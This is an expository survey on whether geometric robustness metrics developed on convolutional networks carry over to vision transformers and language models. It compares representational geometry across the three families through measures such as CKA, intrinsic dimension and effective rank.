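# Whether robustness metrics transfer across convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models

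## Robustness, internal representations and what it means for a metric to transfer

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately changes its inputs to cause errors. An image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" may label it "dog" after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. A chatbot that declines a dangerous request may comply once the user rewords it. Researchers measure robustness in two broad ways. The first is to attack the model and count its errors, which is slow. The second is to examine the lists of numbers that represent inputs inside the model, and infer from their arrangement how hard the model would be to fool. A metric computed the second way, without running any attack, is called a geometric proxy.

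Most geometric proxies were developed on convolutional networks, one design of image classifier. The vision transformer, which also classifies images, and the decoder-only language model, the design behind most chatbots, now matter at least as much. Researchers disagree about whether a score developed on convolutional networks means the same thing for these other designs, partly because "transfer" can mean several things and researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

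### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a classifier $f$ that outputs one score per class and picks the highest. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that makes the pick wrong while staying inside a permitted set of changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, write the condition as

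$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon.$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of a change to the image, and the norm $p$ determines how that size is measured. It is the largest change to any single pixel value when $p=\infty$, and the Euclidean length of the whole change when $p=2$. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the leaderboard's $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, this allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128, and every value in the image can change at once.

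Suppose a classifier gets 94 out of 100 test images right. An attacker perturbs each of those 94 within the budget and makes the classifier get 19 of them wrong. Its clean accuracy is 94% and, because it still gets 75 right, its robust accuracy is 75%. (These are close to real figures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at this budget surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.) The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, which here is 19 out of 94, or about 20%. *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a geometric proxy named the Robustness Difference Index, instead divides all errors on adversarial inputs by the number of adversarial inputs. If the attacker perturbs all 100 images, the six the model originally got wrong count too, and the rate becomes 25%, which is one minus the robust accuracy.

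Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers use an attack to search for harmful perturbations. Because the attack can miss perturbations that a better one would find, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and weak attacks overstate robustness.

The choice of attack can greatly change how robust a network appears. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) attacked a small undefended network in two ways at the same nominal $\varepsilon$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, lowered accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. The other attack, which shifts only the most sensitive pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ and the rest in proportion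 to their sensitivity, lowered it by 5.5 points. To guard against this dependence on the attack, Croce and colleagues score models with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

Accidental corruptions are a different matter. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. Corruption robustness in their sense is an average,

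$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\Pr(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

taken over corruptions $c$ that nobody chose with the classifier in mind. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a worst case over small changes tailored to that classifier. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In their review of transformer failures, Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, conclude that vision transformers often cope better than convolutional networks with natural corruptions and yet remain as vulnerable to attacks. A metric that tracks fog and blur need not track attacks.

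Definitions of robustness are less firm for language models. For images, it makes sense to give the attacker a budget, meaning a limit on how much the input can change, because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. A harmful answer, however, counts as a failure whatever the prompt was. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything, with no budget. Someone also has to judge whether the answer is harmful, and this is usually left to another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accordingly define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks judged to have elicited undesirable behaviour. A 20% success rate against a chatbot therefore measures something largely different from a 20% rate against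 an image classifier.

### From input to representation

Convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models all pass their input through a stack of layers. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations the model computes for it at that layer. The architectures differ mainly in how they combine information from different parts of the input.

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each output value depends only on a small neighbourhood, and the same filter applies everywhere, so shifting an object in the image shifts the response to it. Pooling steps shrink the grid of outputs by keeping the average or maximum of each neighbourhood, which lets later filters cover wider areas of the image. Near the end, the network typically averages each feature over the whole grid, leaving one vector per image, which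 has 2,048 numbers in the widely used ResNet-50.

A vision transformer first divides an image into patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), an image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts with no image content.

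Each self-attention layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer onward. After the last layer, the class token's vector represents the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared this with averaging the patch vectors, which is closer to what a convolutional network does. They stress that convolutional layers are local throughout by design, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

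A decoder-only language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It too turns each token into a vector and applies self-attention, but a causal mask limits each position to using itself and earlier positions. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, a 2024 textbook, describes the mask as a matrix with $-\infty$ in the entries for later positions, which makes their attention weights zero. The model then uses the vector at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. It appends a token chosen from those scores and repeats the process, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

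After "The capital of France is", a language model's vector at "is" has to contain the information that gives "Paris" a high score. The vector serves to predict the next token, and the model's design doesn't require it to sort whole prompts into groups such as harmful and harmless. The model also has a vector at every earlier position, which it uses to predict the token that follows. To get a single representation of a prompt, researchers have to choose one of these vectors or average several.

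In spite of these differences the three designs end alike, at least when the image classifier has a single linear layer on top:

$$z = Wh + b.$$

Here $h$ is the representation at the penultimate layer, the last layer of features before the linear map. The entries of $z$ are the logits, which are raw scores, one per class or token. Softmax turns them into probabilities. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, and a language model commonly has tens of thousands or more. Papers use these terms differently, which matters when comparing results. Song and colleagues call their feature layer penultimate, but give its vectors one entry per class, as logits have.

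### Why people want geometric proxies

Geometric proxies are attractive because they are faster to compute than attacks. Song and colleagues report an average of 4.43 seconds per model for their index, against 133.39 seconds for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps in whatever direction raises the model's error. Stronger attacks take far longer. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on one large model. The paper's own attack-free score ranked fourteen models in 18.2 seconds, using ten images per model. That score compares the structure of an image with the model's sensitivity to each part of it, so it is not a geometric proxy, but the reason for avoiding attacks is the same.

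Wang and colleagues also object on principle to using attacks to measure robustness. Robust accuracy depends on the chosen attack, norm and budget, and nobody can foresee every attack that a deployed model will face. A score that involves no attack cannot miss a weakness because a particular attack failed to find it, though it can miss weaknesses for other reasons.

The rough argument for class-separation proxies is that if a model gathers the inputs of each class into a tight cluster, and the clusters lie far apart, then a typical input lies far from the boundary where the model's answer changes. An attacker would have to move it a long way, which would take a large perturbation. This last step is weak because the clusters and the boundary lie in feature space, while the attacker's budget applies to pixels. Justifying it requires knowing how far a pixel change within the budget can move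 the representation.

Comparing models by a proxy that measures only distances between clean representations assumes that a given distance in feature space protects equally well against attack in every model. Suppose two networks each place an image 10 units from the decision boundary, and the proxy gives them the same score. If an attack within the budget can move the representation by at most 4 units in the first network and by up to 12 in the second, the image is safe in the first but may not be in the second.

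That assumption needs help even among networks of a single design. Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them against attacks, and measured how far an attack moved each network's representations. They regard raw distances as incomparable across networks, so they divide by the median distance within the same network. (Because they run attacks to get the displacement, it is not a geometric proxy in the strict sense.)

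Under FGSM at the largest budget, the networks trained on the milder attack described above lost 72.1 points of accuracy, against 32.6 for the FGSM-trained networks. Their normalised displacement was also larger, at 0.300 against 0.206, so both measures ranked the two defences in the same order. The rankings differed when accuracy was measured under the attack each network had trained against. The networks trained on the milder attack then lost the least accuracy, although their representations moved furthest across the attacks as a whole. Much of this discrepancy seems to arise because those networks were tested on an easier attack. The agreement under a common attack is mildly encouraging for normalised distances within one architecture. Ismalej and colleagues leave convolutional networks and transformers to future work.

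### Three meanings of transfer

Someone who says that a metric transfers to a new architecture family may be claiming any of the following:

1. *Computability*: it is possible to calculate the metric on models of the new family.
2. *Ranking within a family*: among models of that family, higher scores go with higher robustness.
3. *Comparability between families*: a score stands for the same robustness whichever family the model belongs to, so that one list can hold them all.

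The fact that a distance metric can be computed for a model is no evidence that it tracks robustness. Any model that ends in a linear map has a vector $h$, and one can always measure distances between vectors. For a language model, the user must first choose a layer, a token position and what to treat as a class, but any set of choices will produce a number.

Checking how well a score ranks models requires attack results for several models in the family. Wang and colleagues use pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that the score and the attack put in the same order. Their score averages 83.72% across eight test conditions, while random ordering would average 50%. Kendall's $\tau$, another common measure, ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so 83.72% corresponds to about 0.67.

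A metric can rank models well within each family without its values being comparable across families. Suppose two houses have thermometers with no units marked, and one house uses Celsius while the other uses Fahrenheit. Three rooms in the Celsius house read 18, 21 and 25, and three in the Fahrenheit house read 59, 64 and 68. The readings rank the rooms correctly within each house, but the room at 59 appears far warmer than the room at 25 when it is actually ten degrees Celsius colder, since 59 °F is 15 °C.

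The same thing can happen with a robustness metric, as in these invented figures:

| Model | Proxy score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional A | 0.45 | 40% |
| Convolutional B | 0.55 | 50% |
| Convolutional C | 0.65 | 60% |
| Vision transformer D | 0.24 | 45% |
| Vision transformer E | 0.34 | 55% |
| Vision transformer F | 0.44 | 65% |

The proxy correctly orders every pair within each family, but only three of the nine pairs that mix the families. Model F, the most robust of the six, scores below model A, the least robust. Suppose a model in family $k$ with robust accuracy $R$ has score $\varphi_k(R)$, where $\varphi_k$ is an increasing function. The scores then rank models perfectly within each family. We can compare scores between families only if the functions are the same, or if we know them and convert the scores.

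Converting between thermometer scales is easy because both scales have known fixed points. For a geometric proxy, the fixed points would have to be models from each family with known robust accuracy. Measuring that accuracy means running attacks, which uses up some of the computation the proxy saves.

There also has to be a common quantity to convert to. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial, where nobody should compare three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, however many patients took part. Wang and colleagues apply a similar rule to their own score, comparing only models that face the same task, norm, budget and attack, though the architectures may differ. A convolutional network and a vision transformer can be compared this way because both can classify the same images under the same budget. The usual tests for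 image classifiers and chatbots, however, have no shared measure of robustness that a common score could track.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026), a synthesis of nine robustness sources, lists as an untested assumption the idea that RDI generalises beyond the feature geometry of convolutional networks. It proposes a separate calibration for each architecture family.

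## How internal geometry differs among the three architectures

Representational geometry is the way a model arranges its inputs internally: the distances and angles between their representations, how far the representations spread and how many dimensions they fill. If this geometry were similar in convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models, a robustness score developed on one family would have a fair chance of working on the others. Researchers have measured it in all three families, mostly without studying attacks. Their measurements show which of the quantities behind a geometric proxy vary between families regardless of robustness, but not which models are robust.

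### Comparing layers with CKA

Comparing two layers neuron by neuron gets nowhere, because the layers may differ in width and because neuron 5 in one network has no reason to do the job of neuron 5 in another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the layers relate inputs to one another. Run the same $m$ inputs through both layers and collect the representations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ are then both $m \times m$ tables, holding the dot product of every pair of inputs. Centering them with $H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ gives $K' = HKH$ and $L' = HLH$, and

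$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{vec}(K')\cdot\mathrm{vec}(L')}{(m-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

Here vec flattens a table into one long vector, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred similarity tables. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

Rotating, reflecting, uniformly scaling or shifting either layer's representations leaves CKA unchanged, as does renumbering the neurons, but stretching a single direction changes it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a second layer is a copy in which one feature is ten times larger. CKA between them is $(1+10^2)/\sqrt{2(1+10^4)}$, or about 0.71, although the two layers carry identical information. Two models can also have a CKA of 1 when all the distances between representations in one are a hundred times those in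 the other.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, computed CKA similarity between every pair of layers in two ResNets and four vision transformers, most of them trained on a Google dataset of about 300 million images. In the ResNets, early layers resembled one another, as did late layers, but the two groups were much less similar to each other. In the vision transformers, similarity was nearly uniform throughout the network.

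Raghu and colleagues compared the layers of a ResNet with those of a vision transformer. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer was less similar to every part of the ResNet. They suspect that these layers mainly work on the class token, which a ResNet does not have. This complicates the use of geometric proxies, since most are computed from a network's final layers.

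Raghu and colleagues attributed the differences to two causes, one of which is that vision transformers have early access to the whole image. Each self-attention layer contains several attention heads, which operate in parallel with their own weights. A head's reach can be measured as the average distance to the patches it draws on. Even in the lowest layers, some heads drew on near patches and others on distant ones. When the researchers compared subsets of first-block heads with the early ResNet layers, similarity fell steadily as the heads' reach increased. Training also mattered, because the larger vision transformers did not learn to attend locally in their early layers when trained on ImageNet alone, and they performed much worse.

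The other cause is the skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output so that the block computes only a change. ResNets also have skip connections, but in the vision transformers the input carried over was larger relative to the computed change. In the first half of the network, the class token passed through mostly untouched while the patch vectors changed a good deal, and in the second half this reversed. To test whether skip connections cause the uniformity, Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with the skip connections of one block removed. The representations before that block then had very little in common with those after it. Removing the skip connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4%.

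### Intrinsic dimension and the length of representations

A crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional object in a three-dimensional room. Intrinsic dimension is the corresponding number for a set of representations: how many coordinates it takes to locate a point among them, which may be far fewer than the width of the layer. One formal version is the pointwise dimension,

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

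where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data within distance $r$ of $x$. On a flat sheet, halving the radius leaves a quarter of the points, and the exponent is 2.

Nobody can take that limit with finite data, so researchers estimate the dimension from distances to nearest neighbours. The common TwoNN estimator divides each point's distance to its second neighbour by its distance to its first. For $n$ points this gives ratios $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_n$, and the estimate is

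$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\ln\rho_1+\ln\rho_2+\dots+\ln\rho_n}.$$

If second neighbours are always 10% further away than first neighbours, the estimate is about 10. If they are 5% further away, it is about 20.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that estimates of intrinsic dimension cannot be tracking the true dimension across a network's layers. The estimates usually rise through the early layers and fall in the later ones, which researchers have often interpreted as the network building up abstractions. But nearly every neural-network layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor (standard self-attention qualifies only on bounded inputs). A Lipschitz map can never raise the intrinsic dimension, so the true dimension cannot rise where the estimates do. In simulations with known dimensions,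 the estimators also underestimated the dimension by more as it grew.

The mismatch is clearer for language models. A finite vocabulary yields only countably many prompts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero at every layer, so the published estimates for these models measure something other than intrinsic dimension. The zero comes from shrinking the ball until it holds a single prompt, so it has little to do with how 10,000 prompts spread out at ordinary distances. The early rise appears in all three architectures, but this is weak evidence of a shared geometry because the estimator does not recover intrinsic dimension in any of them.

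Schulte and Rügamer looked for what the estimators respond to instead. In three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B), the distances to the first and sixty-fourth neighbours grew by similar amounts through the early layers, so their ratio shrank towards one and the estimate rose. The distances grew because the vectors grew in magnitude. The vectors have 4,096 entries at every hidden layer, so added width cannot explain the growth.

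Vision transformers showed broadly the same growth in vector length with depth. In four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), length decreased with depth. Part of that contrast comes from layer size, because the layers of a convolutional network mostly get narrower with depth. VGG-16's intermediate layers have 400,000 to 800,000 entries. If a typical entry stays the same size, length grows with the square root of the number of entries, so a vector with 800,000 entries is about 14 times as long as one with 4,096. The difference between the families is real, but it is weak evidence about how individual features behave.

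### Effective rank and anisotropy

Effective rank asks how many directions carry a substantial share of the variation. Let $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ be the variances of the representations along their principal directions. The participation ratio is

$$\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals 40 if 40 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. Another definition, which Schulte and Rügamer give, takes the singular values (proportional to the square roots of these variances), normalises them to sum to one, and exponentiates their entropy. The two can disagree wildly. If one direction has 90% of the variance and a hundred others share the remaining 10% equally, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the entropy version is about 59. Effective ranks from papers with different definitions are therefore not comparable.

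Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, reports participation ratios for all three families, using photographs from CIFAR-10 for the vision models and newsgroup posts for the language models:

| Model | Type | Width | Effective rank, early to late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 256 to 2,048 | 6, 13, 33, 43 |
| ViT-B/16 | vision transformer | 768 | 9, 27, 95, 46, 56 |
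| ViT-L/16 | vision transformer | 1,024 | 15, 91, 95, 26, 81 |
| BERT-base | bidirectional text encoder | 768 | 20, 20, 25, 34 |
| GPT-2 | decoder-only | 768 | 2, 2, 6, 1 |

Effective rank rises steadily through the ResNet, while in the vision transformers it peaks in the middle layers and then fluctuates. In GPT-2's final layer it is near 1. BERT, a transformer of the same width given the same posts, reaches 34 in its final layer, so neither text nor self-attention alone explains GPT-2's low figure. The result may not hold for current language models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is the only decoder-only model in the table. GPT-2's final layer still holds information about topic. After projecting it to five dimensions, Majhi found statistically significant separation for 33 of the 45 pairs of newsgroup topics, and for 44 of 45 pairs of topics in a set of Wikipedia abstracts.

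Effective rank also affects how much the distances between points vary. For normally distributed data with participation ratio $r$, the squared distance between two random points has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/r}$ times its mean. ViT-B/16 has a final participation ratio of 56, which gives a standard deviation of 19% of the mean, so most pairs are about equally far apart. If the ratio were 1, the standard deviation would be 141% of the mean, and the average distance would be a poor estimate for most pairs.

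Representations are anisotropic when they point in some directions more than others. A common measure is the average cosine similarity between the representations of different inputs, which is near 0 when the vectors are evenly spread and near 1 when they all point the same way. Schulte and Rügamer found that this average was about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 for Pythia, and that it stayed fairly constant through the hidden layers. It was also fairly constant in the vision transformers, except for a sharp change at the last layer. The four convolutional networks shared a different layer-by-layer pattern.

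The gap between Pythia and the other two models shows that geometry can vary within an architecture family. Two vectors of length $r$ with cosine similarity $c$ lie $r\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so at equal lengths a pair at 0.8 is half as far apart as a pair at 0.2. A proxy based on raw distances could therefore rank these decoder-only models by how strongly their vectors favour a common direction, which nobody has shown to be related to robustness.

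### The case for a shared geometry

These differences may be superficial. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common one, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes earlier findings that support this view. Researchers could often connect the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a simple linear map with surprisingly little loss, and independently trained vision models contained individual units that responded to the same concepts.

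The essay also sets out why convergence might happen. Contrastive learning trains a model to place related items close together and unrelated items far apart. With enough capacity, theory says, the dot product of two representations comes to approximate how much more often the two items occur together than chance would predict:

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle\approx\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+\text{const}.$$

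If images and captions record the same events and neither loses any information, then things that occur together in the world appear together equally often in images and in captions. The right-hand side is then the same for both, so an image model and a text model approximate the same table of dot products.

This would help geometric proxies transfer between models. Two models whose dot products differ only by a constant have the same distances, because the constant cancels in $\|u-v\|^2=\langle u,u\rangle+\langle v,v\rangle-2\langle u,v\rangle$. But the derivation assumes that records lose no information, and a caption usually leaves out pose, lighting and background. It also covers only contrastive learners, so it excludes the supervised classifiers on which researchers developed most robustness proxies. For language models that predict the next token, the essay offers an analogy rather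 than a proof.

Huh and colleagues supported the hypothesis with 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured the share of the two lists that overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. Two papers from 2026 re-examined this evidence and found it weaker than it had seemed.

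Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wide and deep models can score as similar by chance. Take two sets of $n$ independent random vectors with $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions and unit variance in every direction. Their true cross-covariance is zero, but the expected squared size of the sample estimate is $d_xd_y/(n-1)$. This gives CKA a chance baseline that grows with width. For random Gaussian vectors of equal width $d$, the baseline is about $d/(n+d)$, so with 1,024 inputs two unrelated sets of 4,096-dimensional vectors would score roughly 0.8. The baseline is lower for real representations, because for Gaussian data with unequal variances $d$ is replaced by the participation ratio, which is smaller. Depth inflates scores further when researchers search all pairs of layers and report the best match, since the maximum of many chance scores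 exceeds their average.

To correct for this, they shuffle which input goes with which, recompute the score many times, and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. If the published figure is a maximum over layers, they also take the maximum over layers after each shuffle. After this calibration, most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Agreement on which inputs are neighbours remained, but agreement on the distances between those neighbours did not. The 2021 comparison of vision transformers and ResNets is less exposed to this criticism, because Raghu and colleagues approximated an unbiased estimator of HSIC and showed all pairs of layers instead of picking the best.

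Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the remaining agreement between neighbourhoods depends on having few candidates. With only 1,024 candidates, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they kept the 1,024 queries but enlarged the pool to 15 million candidates, the overlap between the ten-neighbour lists of a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLlama, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given more choice, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement held steady when the neighbour list grew in proportion to the pool, at 1% of all candidates, so the two models still share broad categories. They also found that the trend towards better agreement levels off for recent language models.

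Pairs of models from the same modality kept their agreement as the pool grew. The pairs the essay mentions are two sizes of DINOv2 and two sizes of language model. Agreement between such closely related models is a much easier test than agreement between a convolutional network, such as a ResNet, and a vision transformer, even though both work on images.

Radwan (2026) makes the strongest claim about different image architectures. In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, from June 2026, Radwan argues that all modern encoders share 16 directions along which their features vary. The study examined 14 vision encoders, including ResNets, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, Swin and several vision transformers. To find the directions, Radwan passes the same images through a panel of encoders, puts all features on a common scale, joins them into one long vector per image, and takes the 16 directions along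 which these vectors vary most.

The directions found on natural photographs, medical scans, satellite images and microscopy had a median similarity of 0.679, compared with 0.263 for directions computed from raw pixels and 0.19 for random sets of 16 directions. Dropping any one of the five encoders used in this test changed the median by at most about 0.03. In a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, alignment with the shared directions had levelled off by epoch 5 of 50, when accuracy was 46%; accuracy later rose to 76%. Radwan applied the global and nearest-neighbour forms of Gröger and colleagues' calibration to pairs of encoders and reports that agreement remained under both. Agreement was also close among six language models from five families, with a calibrated median of 0.907.

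The figure of 0.679, however, compares image domains rather than architectures. It uses the same five encoders in every domain, so it would be high even if the encoders differed from one another, as long as each behaved consistently across domains. The evidence on architectures is the calibrated comparison of pairs, which separates by a factor of 7.4 the 12 encoders trained with classification, contrastive or caption-matching objectives from the two trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Those two are a ViT-B/16 and a convolutional ConvNeXtV2, and the 12 include another ViT-B/16. This suggests that the training objective shapes the geometry more than the architecture does, which supports comparing models across architectures if their training objectives are similar.

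Two further details limit how useful these findings are for designing a robustness metric. The analysis rescales features before looking for common directions, so it discards differences in scale that a raw distance would keep. Shared directions also did not predict how well encoders transfer to new tasks (rank correlation −0.08 across 14 encoders). Radwan concludes that these directions identify a model's type rather than its quality.

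Even the calibrated neighbourhood result is not enough to support a distance-based proxy, because two models can have the same nearest neighbours for every input and still receive very different scores. If a model's classes form tight, well-separated clusters, doubling the distances between clusters without changing the distances within them leaves every input's ten nearest neighbours the same. But it doubles the ratio of between-class distance to within-class spread, on which RDI is based.

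### Similarity measures disagree

Whether two architectures count as similar depends heavily on the measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests 24 similarity measures on cases where the right answer is at least partly known. Two of its six tests check whether models with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or predictions. Three check whether a measure can tell apart groups of models that differ in how many of their training labels were random, how far they could rely on a planted shortcut, or how much their training data had been altered. The sixth checks whether a measure rates layers as less similar the further apart they are in a network.

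No similarity measure was best for every type of model. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Jaccard similarity, a rarely used measure of overlap between neighbour lists, was the best overall for vision models. A measure could also work on one architecture and fail on another. Projection-weighted CCA compares two layers through their best-correlated directions. It ordered the layers of BERT almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1.00 between similarity and closeness in the network, but the correlation was only 0.11 on a ResNet-18. CKA scored a perfect 1.00 at identifying which ResNet-18s had relied on the same planted shortcut, but 0.38 on the corresponding test with BERT.

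Rescaling the representations also affected the scores. Two of the 24 measures find the rotation that best aligns two sets of representations, and differ only in whether they first rescale each set to unit size. On BERT models trained with different amounts of random labelling, the measure that rescales scored 0.49 and the one that does not scored 0.86, so in that test overall size carried information about what the models had learned. Klabunde and colleagues compared models only within an architecture, so their results do not show which measure to trust when comparing a ResNet with a vision transformer. The results do make it unsafe to assume that a measure validated on one family means the same thing on another.

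Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, did compare across families. They took 35 vision models in six groups: supervised and self-supervised convolutional networks, supervised and self-supervised vision transformers, ConvNeXt (a convolutional design that borrows from transformers) and Swin (a transformer that works on local windows). For each similarity measure they asked how clearly pairs from the same group stood out from pairs that crossed groups, using

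$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores. Values above 2 conventionally count as strong separation.

Measures that could reshape one representation more freely before comparing it with the other separated the groups less. Separation was 2.02 for linear predictivity, which allows any linear map, and 3.03 for Procrustes alignment, which allows only rotations and reflections. It was 3.59 for soft matching, which pairs individual neurons, and 3.95 for representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two models' tables of pairwise dissimilarities without fitting a map.

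This partly reconciles the two camps. The architectures share content in the sense that a linear map can recover much of what one represents from another. But their pairwise dissimilarities still differ recognisably between families, and geometric proxies are computed from pairwise distances. Wu and colleagues point out that their criterion assumes families should look different, so a measure that separates them strongly is not necessarily correct. Their groups differ in training as well as architecture, and some measures clearly separated supervised from self-supervised models of the same design.

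### What a distance-based metric inherits

A proxy measured in raw distance units is affected by anything that increases the scale of the representations. Majhi's measure of class overlap, which in its raw form has units of length, grows a ball around every point of two classes and tracks the shape of the region where the balls meet. Across successive checkpoints of ResNet-20 training runs, overlap relative to chance fell on average at the first epoch, but the raw measure gave 1,125 statistically significant changes at that epoch, all indicating that classes were becoming more entangled. The raw values rose because the features had spread out. In the deepest stage, the value expected from randomly relabelled points had grown twentyfold.

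RDI essentially divides a between-class distance by a within-class spread. This ratio is unchanged by uniform scaling, so the growth of representations in transformers need not affect it. But scale can be informative within an architecture family. Across 96 ResNets, Majhi's raw overlap features predicted test accuracy well ($R^2=0.94$), while the chance-normalised version predicted it poorly ($R^2=0.34$). Normalising a metric may therefore make it easier to compare between families but less informative within each.

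In a transformer, "the last layer" can mean the representations before or after the final normalisation. Language models apply this step just before producing logits, and Schulte and Rügamer found that it made the vectors much longer in Llama and Mistral and much shorter in Pythia. Distances measured before and after normalisation therefore differ, and the direction of the difference depends on the model.

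Measures of class separation that otherwise agree can also diverge in the final layers. In Majhi's ResNets, simple separation statistics and the topological overlap measure all improved with depth. In a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, they disagreed between the sixth block and the penultimate layer. The Fisher ratio (squared distance between class means divided by within-class variance) rose from 2.6 to 4.2, indicating better separation, but overlap relative to chance rose from 0.31 to 0.39, indicating worse separation. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on more data showed no such rise in overlap, so limited training data is a more likely cause than self-attention.

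Majhi compared a vision transformer's class token with the average of its patch vectors, taking both from the same run of the model. In the final layer of ViT-B/16, the 1st percentile of cross-class distances was 14% above the minimum for the class token and 28% above it for the patch average. At block 6, it was 24% above the minimum for both. Wu and colleagues average the patch vectors for consistency with convolutional networks, whereas Schulte and Rügamer use the class token, so the two papers' findings about vision transformers concern different vectors.

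For language models, the usual candidates are the last token's vector and the average of all the tokens' vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, give one reason to prefer the last token. They proved that in decoder-only models two different prompts almost surely get different last-token vectors, so in principle that vector identifies the whole prompt. However, the theorem guarantees only that the vectors differ, even for two prompts with the same meaning. It does not guarantee that the distance between those two vectors will be small.

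The choice of tokens to compare can change a finding. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last tokens of different prompts and found that cosine similarity changed little across the layers of Llama. Viswanathan and colleagues had earlier found that it rose with depth, but they compared tokens within the same prompt, which influence one another through attention.

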